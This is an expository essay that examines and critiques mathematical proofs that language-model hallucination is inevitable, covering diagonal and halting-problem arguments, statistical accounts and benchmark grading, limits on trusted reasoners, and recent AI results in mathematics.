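Hallucination is easier to prove inevitable when it is defined more broadly. *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) counts an incomplete answer, such as one that names only one cause of the First World War, as a hallucination. In the framework of *Innovation* (2026), a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, so even a correct new theorem would be a hallucination.

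### A truth function that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that returns a string for every input string. They represent the truth as a function f that gives the one correct output for each input. Training gives the model examples of f one at a time. Each example may change the model, so training produces a series of versions. They say a model hallucinates if every version gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

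Their proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose that an algorithm can list a collection of models, and put all the versions of all these models into one list, M0, M1, M2 and so on. Put all possible inputs into another list. Then define f as follows:

```
f(input 0) = some string other than M0's answer to input 0
f(input 1) = some string other than M1's answer to input 1
f(input 2) = some string other than M2's answer to input 2
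...
```

Every version is then wrong about at least one input. The definition is not circular, because Xu and colleagues order the list so that version Mn has seen at most the first n examples of f. If f(input n) is instead defined to differ from the answers of all versions M0 to Mn, then Mn is wrong about input n and every later input. An algorithm can compute f by running the models. Since a single model also counts as a collection, every model has some computable truth function that it never fully learns.

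This f need not have anything to do with what is true. If input 17 is "What is 2 + 2?" and M17 answers "4", then f makes some other string the correct answer, so M17 counts as hallucinating even though its sum is right. A program that computes f is also a language model under the paper's definition and never hallucinates with respect to f, but it is not on the list. If we add it, the same construction produces a new truth function that it gets wrong, just as correcting a halting tester leads to a new program that defeats the corrected version.

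Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world", because their formal world "is a part of the real world". But there is a different formal world for every possible f, and the theorem doesn't show that a model errs in the one that matches ours. Guerzhoy's objection to the proof about learning human-like behaviour applies here, since a training method that fails on some truth function may succeed on the real one. Xu and colleagues almost concede this when they write that a model that declines to answer some questions will still hallucinate "in some formal world" if it answers any question from outside its training data.

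### Halting questions as the truth

A truth function that nobody has tailored to the models closes this gap. One example is whether a program halts, which is a matter of fact that people can ask a language model about. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that any model that answers "yes" or "no" to every halting question is wrong about infinitely many of them. The proof is the same table argument that applies to every halting tester. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proves a similar theorem and gives the example of a user who asks whether some Python code with a complex loop will ever finish.

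In this version every model fails on the same truth function, which makes the argument much stronger than the first one. But the questions a model gets wrong still depend on the model, and for each of them, some other model can give the right answer. Mohsin and colleagues describe such questions as ones that "users naturally pose to LLMs". People do ask whether a loop will terminate, but they usually ask about a particular loop, and the theorem doesn't show that the model will get that loop wrong.

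Banerjee and colleagues also rely on the halting problem. According to a summary in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), they first argue that a model cannot verify its answers because its training data are incomplete, then reduce the task of detecting its own hallucinations to the halting problem. The second step supports the conclusion that no program can recognise every false statement, since some statements are about whether programs halt. But they go much further, claiming that every stage of a language model's work, from collecting the data to generating text, has a "non-zero probability of producing hallucinations", and that fact-checking cannot remove it. An undecidability theorem establishes that a program fails on certain inputs, but not how likely anyone is to enter them.

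Kalai and colleagues refute the general claim with a simple example. A system could answer questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would not be very useful.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, applies the argument to understanding what a user wants. It argues that a model that always recognised the intent behind a request could be used to decide whether any given Turing machine accepts any given input, which is an undecidable problem. At most, this rules out a model that is right about every possible request, including requests that encode Turing machines. A request for the time of the next train, for example, does not encode one. The survey also infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that some propositions are "fundamentally unresolvable", but neither theorem establishes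 this for any particular proposition.

Xu and colleagues also list decidable tasks on which a model with limited computing time must fail. One is to write out every n-letter string that can be made from two given letters, and for n = 40 there are more than a trillion. Another is deciding whether statements of Presburger arithmetic are true. The worst cases take doubly exponential time, so a model that always answers within exponential time must get some of them wrong. These tasks are infeasible for people too, and a model could sensibly reply to the first that the list is too long to write.

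### From infinitely many inputs to everyday errors

Later surveys used these theorems to explain the errors people see in chatbots. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the results of Xu and colleagues and concludes that developers should aim for "robust reduction and effective management" of hallucinations instead of trying to eliminate them. Mohsin and colleagues argue that because each model fails on infinitely many inputs, hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

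The printed proof of this theorem contains a slip. It picks the model to contradict at input k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the construction contradicts each model only once. Contradicting the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on would repair the proof, because every model then comes up infinitely often. The theorem is therefore true, but it does not justify the word "pervasive".

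Newspapers and magazines also repeated the claim. Scientific American published "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating" in 2024, and a Nature headline in January 2025 began "AI hallucinations can't be stopped". Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that the Nature article and an online encyclopedia both refer to the computability results as fundamental limits. They set out to show that the results do not imply such limits in practice.

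### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

An infinite set of inputs can be extremely rare. Suppose that inputs of length n have a total probability of 2^-n, so that half of all inputs have one symbol, a quarter have two, and so on. The probability of an input longer than 40 symbols is then:

```
2^-41 + 2^-42 + 2^-43 + ...  =  2^-40  =  about 10^-12
```

A model that is right about every input of up to 40 symbols and wrong about every longer one makes infinitely many errors, because there are infinitely many longer inputs. Yet its users would see about one error in a trillion questions. The same can happen with the truth function that Xu and colleagues construct. If the construction orders inputs from shortest to longest, a model far down its list of models can be right about everything that anyone is likely to type.

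Suzuki and colleagues prove both halves of this picture. Their negative theorem strengthens the one by Xu and colleagues, because it gives a single truth function on which every computable model errs infinitely often. For the positive theorem, they assume that each question has at least one acceptable answer and that questions arrive at random from some fixed distribution. A model's hallucination probability is the chance that it gives an unacceptable answer to a random question. They show that one training method works in every case, in the following sense:

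```
For any distribution of questions, and any ε and η above 0,
there is a number m such that, whatever the truth is,
training on m or more good examples gives a model with
hallucination probability below ε, with probability at least 1 - η.
```

The examples are good if they are independent random draws from the distribution that users' questions come from and every example has an acceptable answer. The number m depends on the distribution, and calculating m in advance also requires knowing how quickly long questions become rare.

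The training method in the proof is rote memorisation. The model stores every example in a table, returns the stored answer if a question is in the table, and returns an empty string otherwise. As the examples accumulate, the chance that a new question is already in the table approaches 100 per cent. Suzuki and colleagues use this model only to show that a low error rate is possible without assuming anything about grammar, meaning or even whether the truth is computable.

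Because the method assumes so little, it needs a very large number of examples. For the distribution above, with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, more than 99 per cent of questions have eight symbols or fewer, but the formula in the paper requires about 7 × 10^16 examples to be 99 per cent sure of an error rate below 1 per cent. Suzuki and colleagues also show that in the worst case no other method could succeed with far fewer, because if the correct answers could be anything, the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. In practice answers follow patterns, so a model that has learned to add doesn't need to memorise every sum.

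Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault, and that diagonal arguments cannot explain the trouble. That is a fair reading of the two theorems, with one reservation about the word "negligible". They defend the word by noting that information theory routinely ignores errors whose probability engineers can make as small as they like, though they admit that whether such errors can be ignored may depend on the field. The defence works when questions arrive at random. But someone trying to make a model fail will search for the rare inputs that defeat it, as virus authors do with scanners, and a low average error rate gives little protection against that.

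### Answering "I don't know"

The positive theorem assumes that every question has an acceptable answer, which can hold even for questions that seem to have none. Suzuki and colleagues point out that a model asked "Is the continuum hypothesis true?" can correctly reply that ZFC neither proves nor refutes it. A model can also decline to answer. A model that declines every question never hallucinates, so it is more useful to ask how many questions a model can answer without ever being wrong.

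Imamura studies this using what amounts to a partial decider that answers "I don't know" instead of "unknown". The limit on such systems comes from computable inseparability, which a short program can illustrate. Call a program a yes-printer if it prints "yes" and stops when run on its own text, and a no-printer if it prints "no" and stops. Many programs are neither. Suppose that a function `sort(p)` always returns an answer, and that it returns "yes" for every yes-printer and "no" for every no-printer. For all other programs it may return anything, including "unknown". Then consider:

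```
contrary(p):
    if sort(p) returns "yes":
        print "no"
    else:
        print "yes"
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it always prints something, because `sort` always returns. If `sort` returns "yes", `contrary` is a no-printer, so `sort` should have returned "no". If `sort` returns "no" or "unknown", `contrary` is a yes-printer, so `sort` should have returned "yes". Since `sort` is wrong in every case, no such function exists. Yes-printers and no-printers are therefore computably inseparable, meaning that no algorithm that always finishes can put all yes-printers on one side and all no-printers on the other, however it treats other programs.

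This goes beyond the halting proof. The hard cases for a halting tester are programs that run for ever. `sort` is excused from judging those and only has to be right about programs that stop and print an answer, but it still cannot exist.

The same obstacle applies to sentences of arithmetic. For any program p, take the sentence "p prints 'yes' when run on its own text". Writing out the run proves this sentence if p is a yes-printer and refutes it if p is a no-printer. A system that answered "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one could therefore do the job of `sort`. So no computable system that always responds can answer correctly on all provable and refutable sentences of arithmetic, even if it may say "I don't know" about every sentence that the axioms leave open. This holds for any consistent set of axioms that contains basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer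 can check.

The condition that the system always responds is essential. A program that lists all proofs until it finds a proof or a refutation of the given sentence is right about every provable and every refutable sentence, but it runs forever on the independent ones. Imamura notes this exception and shows that other, more complicated pairs of sets defeat even programs that are allowed to run forever. In any case, a chatbot has to reply at some point. If its developers have it calculate a time limit from the sentence and say "I don't know" when the time runs out, it will fail to settle some provable or refutable sentences, whatever formula they use for the limit.

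Developers can still make a system answer correctly for any single provable or refutable sentence by storing the answer, as they can for any single halting question. For instance, if `sort` returns "unknown" for `contrary`, then `contrary` prints "yes", which anyone can see by running it.

Imamura presents the result as a consequence of classical theorems and makes no claim about how often real models must decline to answer. The result doesn't apply to decidable theories such as Presburger arithmetic, where an algorithm can answer every question. As Imamura points out, the existence of such an algorithm doesn't show whether a deployed language model will answer those questions correctly.

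### Birthdays and exam scores

Kalai and colleagues trace errors such as invented birthdays to the way developers train and test language models. Undecidability and inseparability do not explain these errors. In the first stage of training, a base model learns to predict a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits this text well would make some errors even if all the text were true.

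The proof compares generating statements with classifying them as true or false. Any base model can serve as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. Apart from some correction terms, the model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and randomly chosen errors. If nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, the classifier does badly, so the model must produce many errors.

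Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern connects a person to a date. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with probability at least 99 per cent:

```
error rate  >=  s  -  2/W  -  (35 + 6 ln N)/√N  -  d
```

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the data, W is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday, and d measures how badly calibrated the model is. Roughly, a model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they occur in the data. With 100 million examples, 20 per cent of them birthdays that appear only once, the error rate is at least about 18 per cent minus d. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient, perfectly calibrated method whose error rate is at most about 20 per cent in this example, so the bound is close to the best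 possible.

The share of facts that appear only once in the data indicates how many never appear. If many people's birthdays appear only once, many others are probably missing. Turing devised this method of estimating what a sample has missed, so he contributed to both the statistical and the computability explanations of hallucination.

A base model can avoid these errors only by being badly calibrated, for example by saying "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. The usual training objective pushes it towards good calibration, but later stages of training need not do so. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Some errors also disappear when the model improves. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and found the single D.

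Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through the later stages because of how people grade the models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave some. They propose that each question should state a confidence target. With a target of 90 per cent, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero. A model that is 80 per cent sure would then lose one point on average by answering, so it should say "I don't know".

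Three of the four people who wrote the paper worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that hallucinations are fixable. Anyone can check the mathematics, but whether changing the grading would be enough is an empirical question. Figures OpenAI published in 2025 offer some evidence. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined 1 per cent of the questions, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. Declining more often removed about two-thirds of the errors but few of the correct answers. However, the newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, so it was poor at judging when to decline.

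Users may not reward the improvement either. Imamura mentions 2024 experiments in which many people preferred confident falsehoods to an admission that the system did not know.

### The best case for inevitability

People who defend the inevitability results can rely on the halting problem instead of the constructed truth function. No company can honestly promise a system that gives a definite, correct answer to every question. More data, a different architecture or better prompts will not change this, and neither will a second model that checks the first, because the two together form one program and the theorem applies to it. Xu and colleagues exempt models that use external aids such as databases and code interpreters, because their theorem covers only models that learn from examples. The halting argument covers these models too, as long as the whole system is a program that always answers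 "yes" or "no".

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues, without relying on computability, that any learner that has to generalise to an unbounded, changing world will sometimes be wrong, as people are. This challenges a condition of the positive theorem of Suzuki and colleagues, that the training examples come from the same distribution as the questions. They explicitly leave aside cases where the two differ. For example, a model that finished training in spring may answer a question in autumn about who holds a public office, with no sign that there has been an election since. Saying "I don't know" helps only if the model can tell that its information may be out of date. Access to current news would remove this particular error, but the world can change in ways that the news has not yet reported.

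Xu and colleagues conclude that language models shouldn't make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control. This is good advice for models that get a quarter of a set of factual questions wrong, but the reason for it is that measured error rate, and it would be equally good advice if every problem were decidable. The theorems therefore don't show that it will always apply. A system that answers only when it has a proof that an independent program has checked can be safe to rely on for the questions it answers, provided that the formal statement it proved is the one its users had in mind.

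## The claim that a trusted AI must fail where humans succeed

An AI system can avoid false answers by saying "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but this leaves some questions unanswered. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) argue that some of those questions will always be easy for people. For any AI system that never makes a false claim and that people trust, they construct a question about a computer program that the system cannot answer but that people who trust the system can answer with a short proof. Panigrahy and Sharan later published a revised version under a narrower title, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*.

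The proof applies Turing's halting argument to a system that may decline to answer. Its conclusion about people and machines depends almost entirely on three definitions.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

In both versions, an AI system takes an instance of a task and either answers it or abstains. The revised paper defines three properties:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
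- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate. They may base this on a proof, on tests or on both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system is human-level if it has some chance above zero of solving every instance that a human can solve with a proof.

The 2025 version calls accurate systems "safe" and human-level systems "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Under its Theorem 1.5, a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI system. Panigrahy and Sharan prove this for three tasks: checking whether programs halt, planning a sequence of moves, and finding out whether a network has a route from one point to another. In their summary, a system can have at most two of the three properties.

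### A program that runs its own verifier

For halting questions, an accurate system is a partial decider. Suppose that `verifier(p)` always finishes and returns "halts", "runs forever" or "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan build a program around it:

```
defiant():
    if verifier(defiant) returns "halts":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

An accurate verifier cannot return "halts" for this program, because `defiant` would then loop and the answer would be false. The verifier must therefore return something else, which makes `defiant` halt. "Runs forever" would also be a false answer, so the verifier returns "don't know". Anyone who assumes that the verifier is accurate can use these steps to prove that `defiant` halts.

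The full proof also covers verifiers that sometimes run forever or make random choices. It relies on the fact that a finished run leaves a finite record, and a program can check whether each step in a record follows the verifier's rules. The new program takes a program p and a record as its input:

```
defiant(p, record):
    if record is not a complete run of verifier on p: return 0
    if record does not end in "p halts on every input": return 0
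    return "not" followed by the output of p(p, record)
```

If the verifier is accurate, `defiant` halts on every input. The program reaches its last line, which runs p, only when a genuine run of the verifier approved p, so p halts on every input, including this one. But the verifier cannot approve `defiant`. If some run did, and r were its record, then `defiant(defiant, r)` would reach its last line and call itself with the same input forever. The approval would be false, which contradicts the verifier's accuracy. If a randomised verifier had even a tiny chance of approving `defiant`, such a record would exist, so the chance is exactly zero.

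Panigrahy and Sharan state this second half without assuming accuracy, but it needs that assumption, because a verifier that approves every program also approves `defiant`. They argue that the program would otherwise have two different outputs for one input, when in fact it would have no output. This error does not affect the theorem, which assumes accuracy anyway.

Panigrahy and Sharan also show that, in networks with about T points, an accurate system that runs for slightly less than T steps must abstain on some question with a short proof, for the same reason that `quick_halts` cannot exist. They then relax accuracy to calibration. A system is calibrated in their sense if, whenever it says "halts" with probability p, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p. They construct a program that estimates how often the system says "halts" about that program, loops if the estimate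 is above half, and otherwise stops. If the system is calibrated and always finishes, it never says that the program halts, although the program halts at least 99 per cent of the time. They conclude that the system always abstains, but under their definition it could also say "does not halt" up to a quarter of the time.

### What trust contributes

The short version of the proof does not require trust. If the verifier always finishes, anyone can run `defiant` and find out whether it halts. If the verifier abstains or wrongly returns "runs forever", the program stops, and its run proves that it halts. If the verifier wrongly returns "halts", anyone who has seen that answer can prove that the program loops. In every case, a person can get a provably correct answer that the system doesn't give.

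So no system that always finishes and makes no random choices is human-level by this definition, regardless of whether it is accurate or trusted.

A system that makes random choices can satisfy the definition trivially. A program that tosses a coin to answer either "halts on every input" or "does not" has a 50 per cent chance of being right about each program, so it is human-level. The revised paper specifies that a system need not supply a proof with its answer, so the coin-tossing program still qualifies.

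Trust matters when watching the program run for any finite time can't settle the question. The longer `defiant` has infinitely many inputs, so nobody can try them all, but the assumption that the verifier is accurate covers every input. The conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption. People who trust a verifier that approves everything can use the same proof to conclude that `defiant` halts on every input, and they will be wrong.

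Panigrahy and Sharan write that looser definitions of the three properties might be compatible and still useful, and that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting instances. They add, more speculatively, that programs that query a general-purpose AI system about themselves may not be far-fetched. Programs that call AI systems are common, but `defiant` must also do the opposite of what the system predicts, and few people would want a program to do that.

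### There is no best verifier

A second AI system that trusts the verifier can easily answer the question that the verifier cannot. As with a halting tester, a programmer who trusts the verifier can correct it on this one question, and the new version is accurate if the old one was.

The new version has its own `defiant` program, and Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that improving the system only moves the problem one step further. That is true of the problem as a whole, but each new version answers the question that the previous one left open. Suppose verifier A answers "halts" for B's `defiant` program and "don't know" for everything else, and verifier B does the same for A's. Both are accurate, and each solves an instance that the other misses. By the reasoning in the paper's title, each must fail where the other succeeds.

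A verifier cannot use the assumption of its own accuracy in this way. If programmers changed it to infer "halts" from its own accuracy, `defiant` would loop and the verifier would no longer be accurate. A new system can assume the old one's accuracy without this problem, much as ZF can gain the axiom "ZF is consistent" and remain consistent, as long as what ZF proves about halting is true.

An appendix to the 2025 paper contains a variant that leads to a more general result. Take any partial decider for halting, including one that sometimes never returns, and build this program:

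```
missed():
    if decider(missed) returns "runs forever":
        stop
    else:
        loop forever
```

`missed` would stop if the decider returned "runs forever" and loop if it returned "halts", so either answer would be wrong. A partial decider gives no wrong answers, so it must return "unknown" or never return, and in either case `missed` runs forever. The construction only inserts the decider's text into a template, so a short program can take the text of any partial decider and write a program that runs forever without the decider ever returning "runs forever" for it.

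So no partial decider is the best one. Adding the answer for `missed` to a table gives a decider that is right about everything the old one was right about, plus one more program. Programmers could automate this repair with a single program that produces every successive `missed` program and recognises them all. But that program is itself a partial decider, so the template produces a program that it misses. Gumbau Mezquita objects to a similar endless chain of AI supervisors, but a safety engineer with one program to check only needs to find a verifier that settles that program, even if the chain never ends.

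Once again the order of the words decides what the result means:

```
for every partial decider there is a non-halting program it misses   (true)
there is a non-halting program that every partial decider misses     (false)
```

The second claim is false. For any program that never halts, a decider can answer "runs forever" for that program and "unknown" for every other program, and it will never be wrong.

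### Judging a person by the same definitions

The theorem compares one AI system with all of humanity, because a system fails if any human can prove something it cannot answer. An individual person would also fail this test.

Suppose engineers build a machine that shows Alice the question "Will this machine stop?" and reads her reply. If she says yes, the machine runs forever. If she says anything else, or nothing within a day, it stops. Alice never makes a false claim, and her friend Bob knows this. She cannot say yes, because that would make her answer false, so Bob can prove that the machine will stop. Alice is accurate and trusted, but she cannot solve an instance that a human can easily solve, so by the definition she is not human-level. If the machine questioned Bob instead, Alice could solve it and he could not.

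The theorem covers only systems that a program defines, so one might object that it doesn't cover a machine with a person inside. If a computer could imitate Alice exactly, the engineers could replace her with the imitation, and the machine would be an ordinary program. If no computer could, the theorem would not apply to her, but she still couldn't give the right answer.

Once the machine has stopped, Alice can report that it halted. An AI system can do the same if a user adds a log of the finished run to the question, because this input differs from the one `defiant` contains. The formal definition excludes this case because it lets the user supply only the program.

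Real people do not meet the condition of accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge a long line of research on the limits and errors of human reasoning, and write that they are not arguing that people are strictly superior to AI. Their theorem gives no reason to think that people are. The people in the proof have an advantage over the system only because `defiant` does not depend on their answers.

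A more ambitious argument does claim that people are superior. The philosopher John Lucas proposed it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Suppose a machine can prove exactly the theorems of some formal system T. Gödel's method produces a statement that T does not prove, for example that a certain program built from T runs forever. A person who follows the construction sees that the statement is true, and so can do something the machine cannot. Since this works for any T, Lucas and Penrose conclude that no machine matches the human mind.

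The standard reply challenges the step where the person "sees" that the statement is true. Gödel's construction shows only that if T is consistent, the program runs forever, and T can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that the program runs forever, the person must also know that T is consistent. Most mathematicians would say they know this for a short list of axioms about whole numbers. But the argument must also cover a T that captures everything the person can prove, which might be a description of a brain too large for anyone to survey. As Panigrahy and Sharan put it, a core objection is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Frege, for example, was a careful logician, but the axioms he chose were inconsistent.

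Lucas and Penrose can show that for every system a person knows to be consistent, the person can prove something that the system does not. A program can do this too, by taking the system's axioms, assuming that the system is consistent, and printing the same statement. Neither the person nor the program can do it for a system that describes all of their own reasoning, unless they can first establish that this system is consistent. Turing made a related point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950, arguing that a person who catches out one machine has triumphed over that machine and not over all machines at once.

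Panigrahy and Sharan rightly distinguish their theorem from this argument. They make the missing premise a hypothesis and call it trust. This makes the theorem valid but narrows its scope. People who know that a system is accurate can draw a conclusion that would become false if the system announced it.

### A missed truth for every checker

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses a relative of Gödel's theorem to set limits on AI systems in general. The paper considers a chatbot whose operator has a policy that blocks some prompts. It also considers a checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the proof shows that the statement is true. Theorem 2 states that for any checker there is a true statement for which it accepts no proof.

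The proof follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who published this form of Gödel's theorem in 1974. For a prompt x and a number n, take the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits". There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of n bits or less, and each prints at most one prompt, while the policy blocks infinitely many prompts. The statement must therefore be true for infinitely many of them. Now consider:

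```
search(n):
    try every blocked prompt x with every proof, shortest first
    if the checker accepts a proof that every program
        that prints x is longer than n bits:
            print x and stop
```

This program consists of a fixed part, which includes the checker, and the number n. If the fixed part has a million bits, the program for n = 2,000,000 is only about 21 bits longer. If it found a proof, it would print x. But it is far shorter than two million bits, and the checker would have just accepted a proof that no program that short prints x. So the checker accepts no proof of any of these statements, even though infinitely many are true.

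The argument is sound for any checker that accepts only truths, as long as a program can recognise which prompts the policy blocks. Vassilev infers that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". But the truths that the checker misses are about the lengths of programs that print a prompt, not about whether the policy blocks it. Suppose the policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". A filter that searches for the word enforces this policy perfectly, even though the theorem still holds for it. This policy would be poor, because people can ask about bombs without using the word. Harmful prompts are hard to block mainly because nobody has an exact definition of them.

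Vassilev then extends the theorem from blocked prompts to all statements and concludes that AI systems, like humans, are limited, so that "there are truths they will never be able to prove". If this means that each AI system has some truth it will never prove, it is correct for a system with a fixed set of accurate methods. But the sentence is easily read as saying that some truths are out of reach of every AI system, which the theorem does not show. The theorem shows that for every checker there is a truth for which it accepts no proof, but adding that truth as an axiom gives a new checker that accepts a one-line proof of it.

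In this case people can find suitable axioms by tossing coins. Let x be the result of 2,000,040 tosses, written as 0s and 1s. The chance that some program of two million bits or less prints x is below 2^-39, or about two in a trillion. So it is almost certainly true that no such program exists, but the checker above accepts no proof of this. Adding the statement as an axiom carries a tiny risk of error and gives a stronger checker, which still misses other statements of the same kind with a larger n. Vassilev accepts that AI systems may prove scientific truths that people have not yet proved or discovered.

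Two further theorems make the same claims for real chatbots, which limit the length of prompts. These theorems are false as stated. A length limit leaves finitely many prompts, and only finitely many of these statements are true, so a checker that contains a table of exactly the true ones misses none. Vassilev's proof has two cases. In the first, short programs print all the blocked prompts, so the statement is false for every prompt, and the proof wrongly counts the checker's refusal to accept it as a missed truth. In the second, the proof needs the search program to be shorter than n, but a checker that contains such a table is too long for that. Nobody could build the table for a real chatbot, which makes the task infeasible but does not prove an incompleteness theorem.

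### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to compare these theorems with what AI systems do, because the undecidable problem that Church and Turing started from is whether a statement has a proof. Mathematicians work on instances of this problem one at a time, and since 2025 AI systems have too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an unreleased model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, and presents ten more results on long-standing problems.

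Companies choose which results to announce, so Epoch AI used a fixed list of problems for the test described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, to select the most significant and difficult of the 652 that were still open, and he chose 68. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with 300 dollars of computing and 72 hours, and must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. On 1 September 2026 Epoch AI reported results for five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one by finding a counterexample and one by proving the conjecture. The other four solved none.

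Every failed attempt ended because it ran out of money or time. Astra solved three more problems when Epoch AI gave it further attempts with larger budgets, which cost more than 220,000 dollars in total. It solved one in two of four attempts and each of the others in one of three. Some of the cost comes from having to write the proofs in Lean. The disproof from May 2026 took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model could therefore find a proof and still fail the test.

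Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by 29 October, eight weeks later, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. OpenAI's October release accounts for many of them. The two solved problems of 1 September therefore measured what one model could do on one budget, and no theorem about undecidability would have predicted that number or kept it from rising.

The October release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. The success rate is hard to judge because OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA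 entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish them.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. The rest need human readers to check them, and some had mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covers the first withdrawals, which Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) traces to a sign error in a proof. The Techno-Science article adds that OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts. Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI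 consulted did not endorse the findings. In Panigrahy and Sharan's terms, the model is not accurate, and mathematicians trust Lean rather than the model.

A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a group led by Anders Hansen in Cambridge found that the accompanying paper does not match the Lean code. Hansen thinks that the code does solve the problem, by a different route. A dispute over another of the seven problems is more serious. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. After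 the Lean code appeared, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argued that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes.

On the same day, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain logical puzzles take exponential time to solve. If mathematicians confirm the disproof, some problems that people considered infeasible at large sizes may have much faster algorithms. The halting problem will remain undecidable, because Turing's theorem does not depend on an unproven assumption.

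The largest result so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic researchers released a version of about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes favourable checks by Sutherland and by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognised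 the proof, and Rubinstein's 265-page explanation of it for human readers is still incomplete.

Whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is also an instance of the halting problem. Yedidia and Aaronson, who built the machine Z, built another machine with 5,372 states that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. If the proof is correct, that machine runs forever.

People trust Lean's proof checker, and it is accurate if its rules are consistent. In that case it too must miss some non-halting programs that people who trust it can settle. Some of the 51 unsolved problems on Bloom's list could in principle also be independent of Lean's axioms, and then no proof or disproof would pass the test, however capable the AI system. Repeated failures would not reveal this, because a problem that only needed a longer proof or a new idea would produce the same failures.
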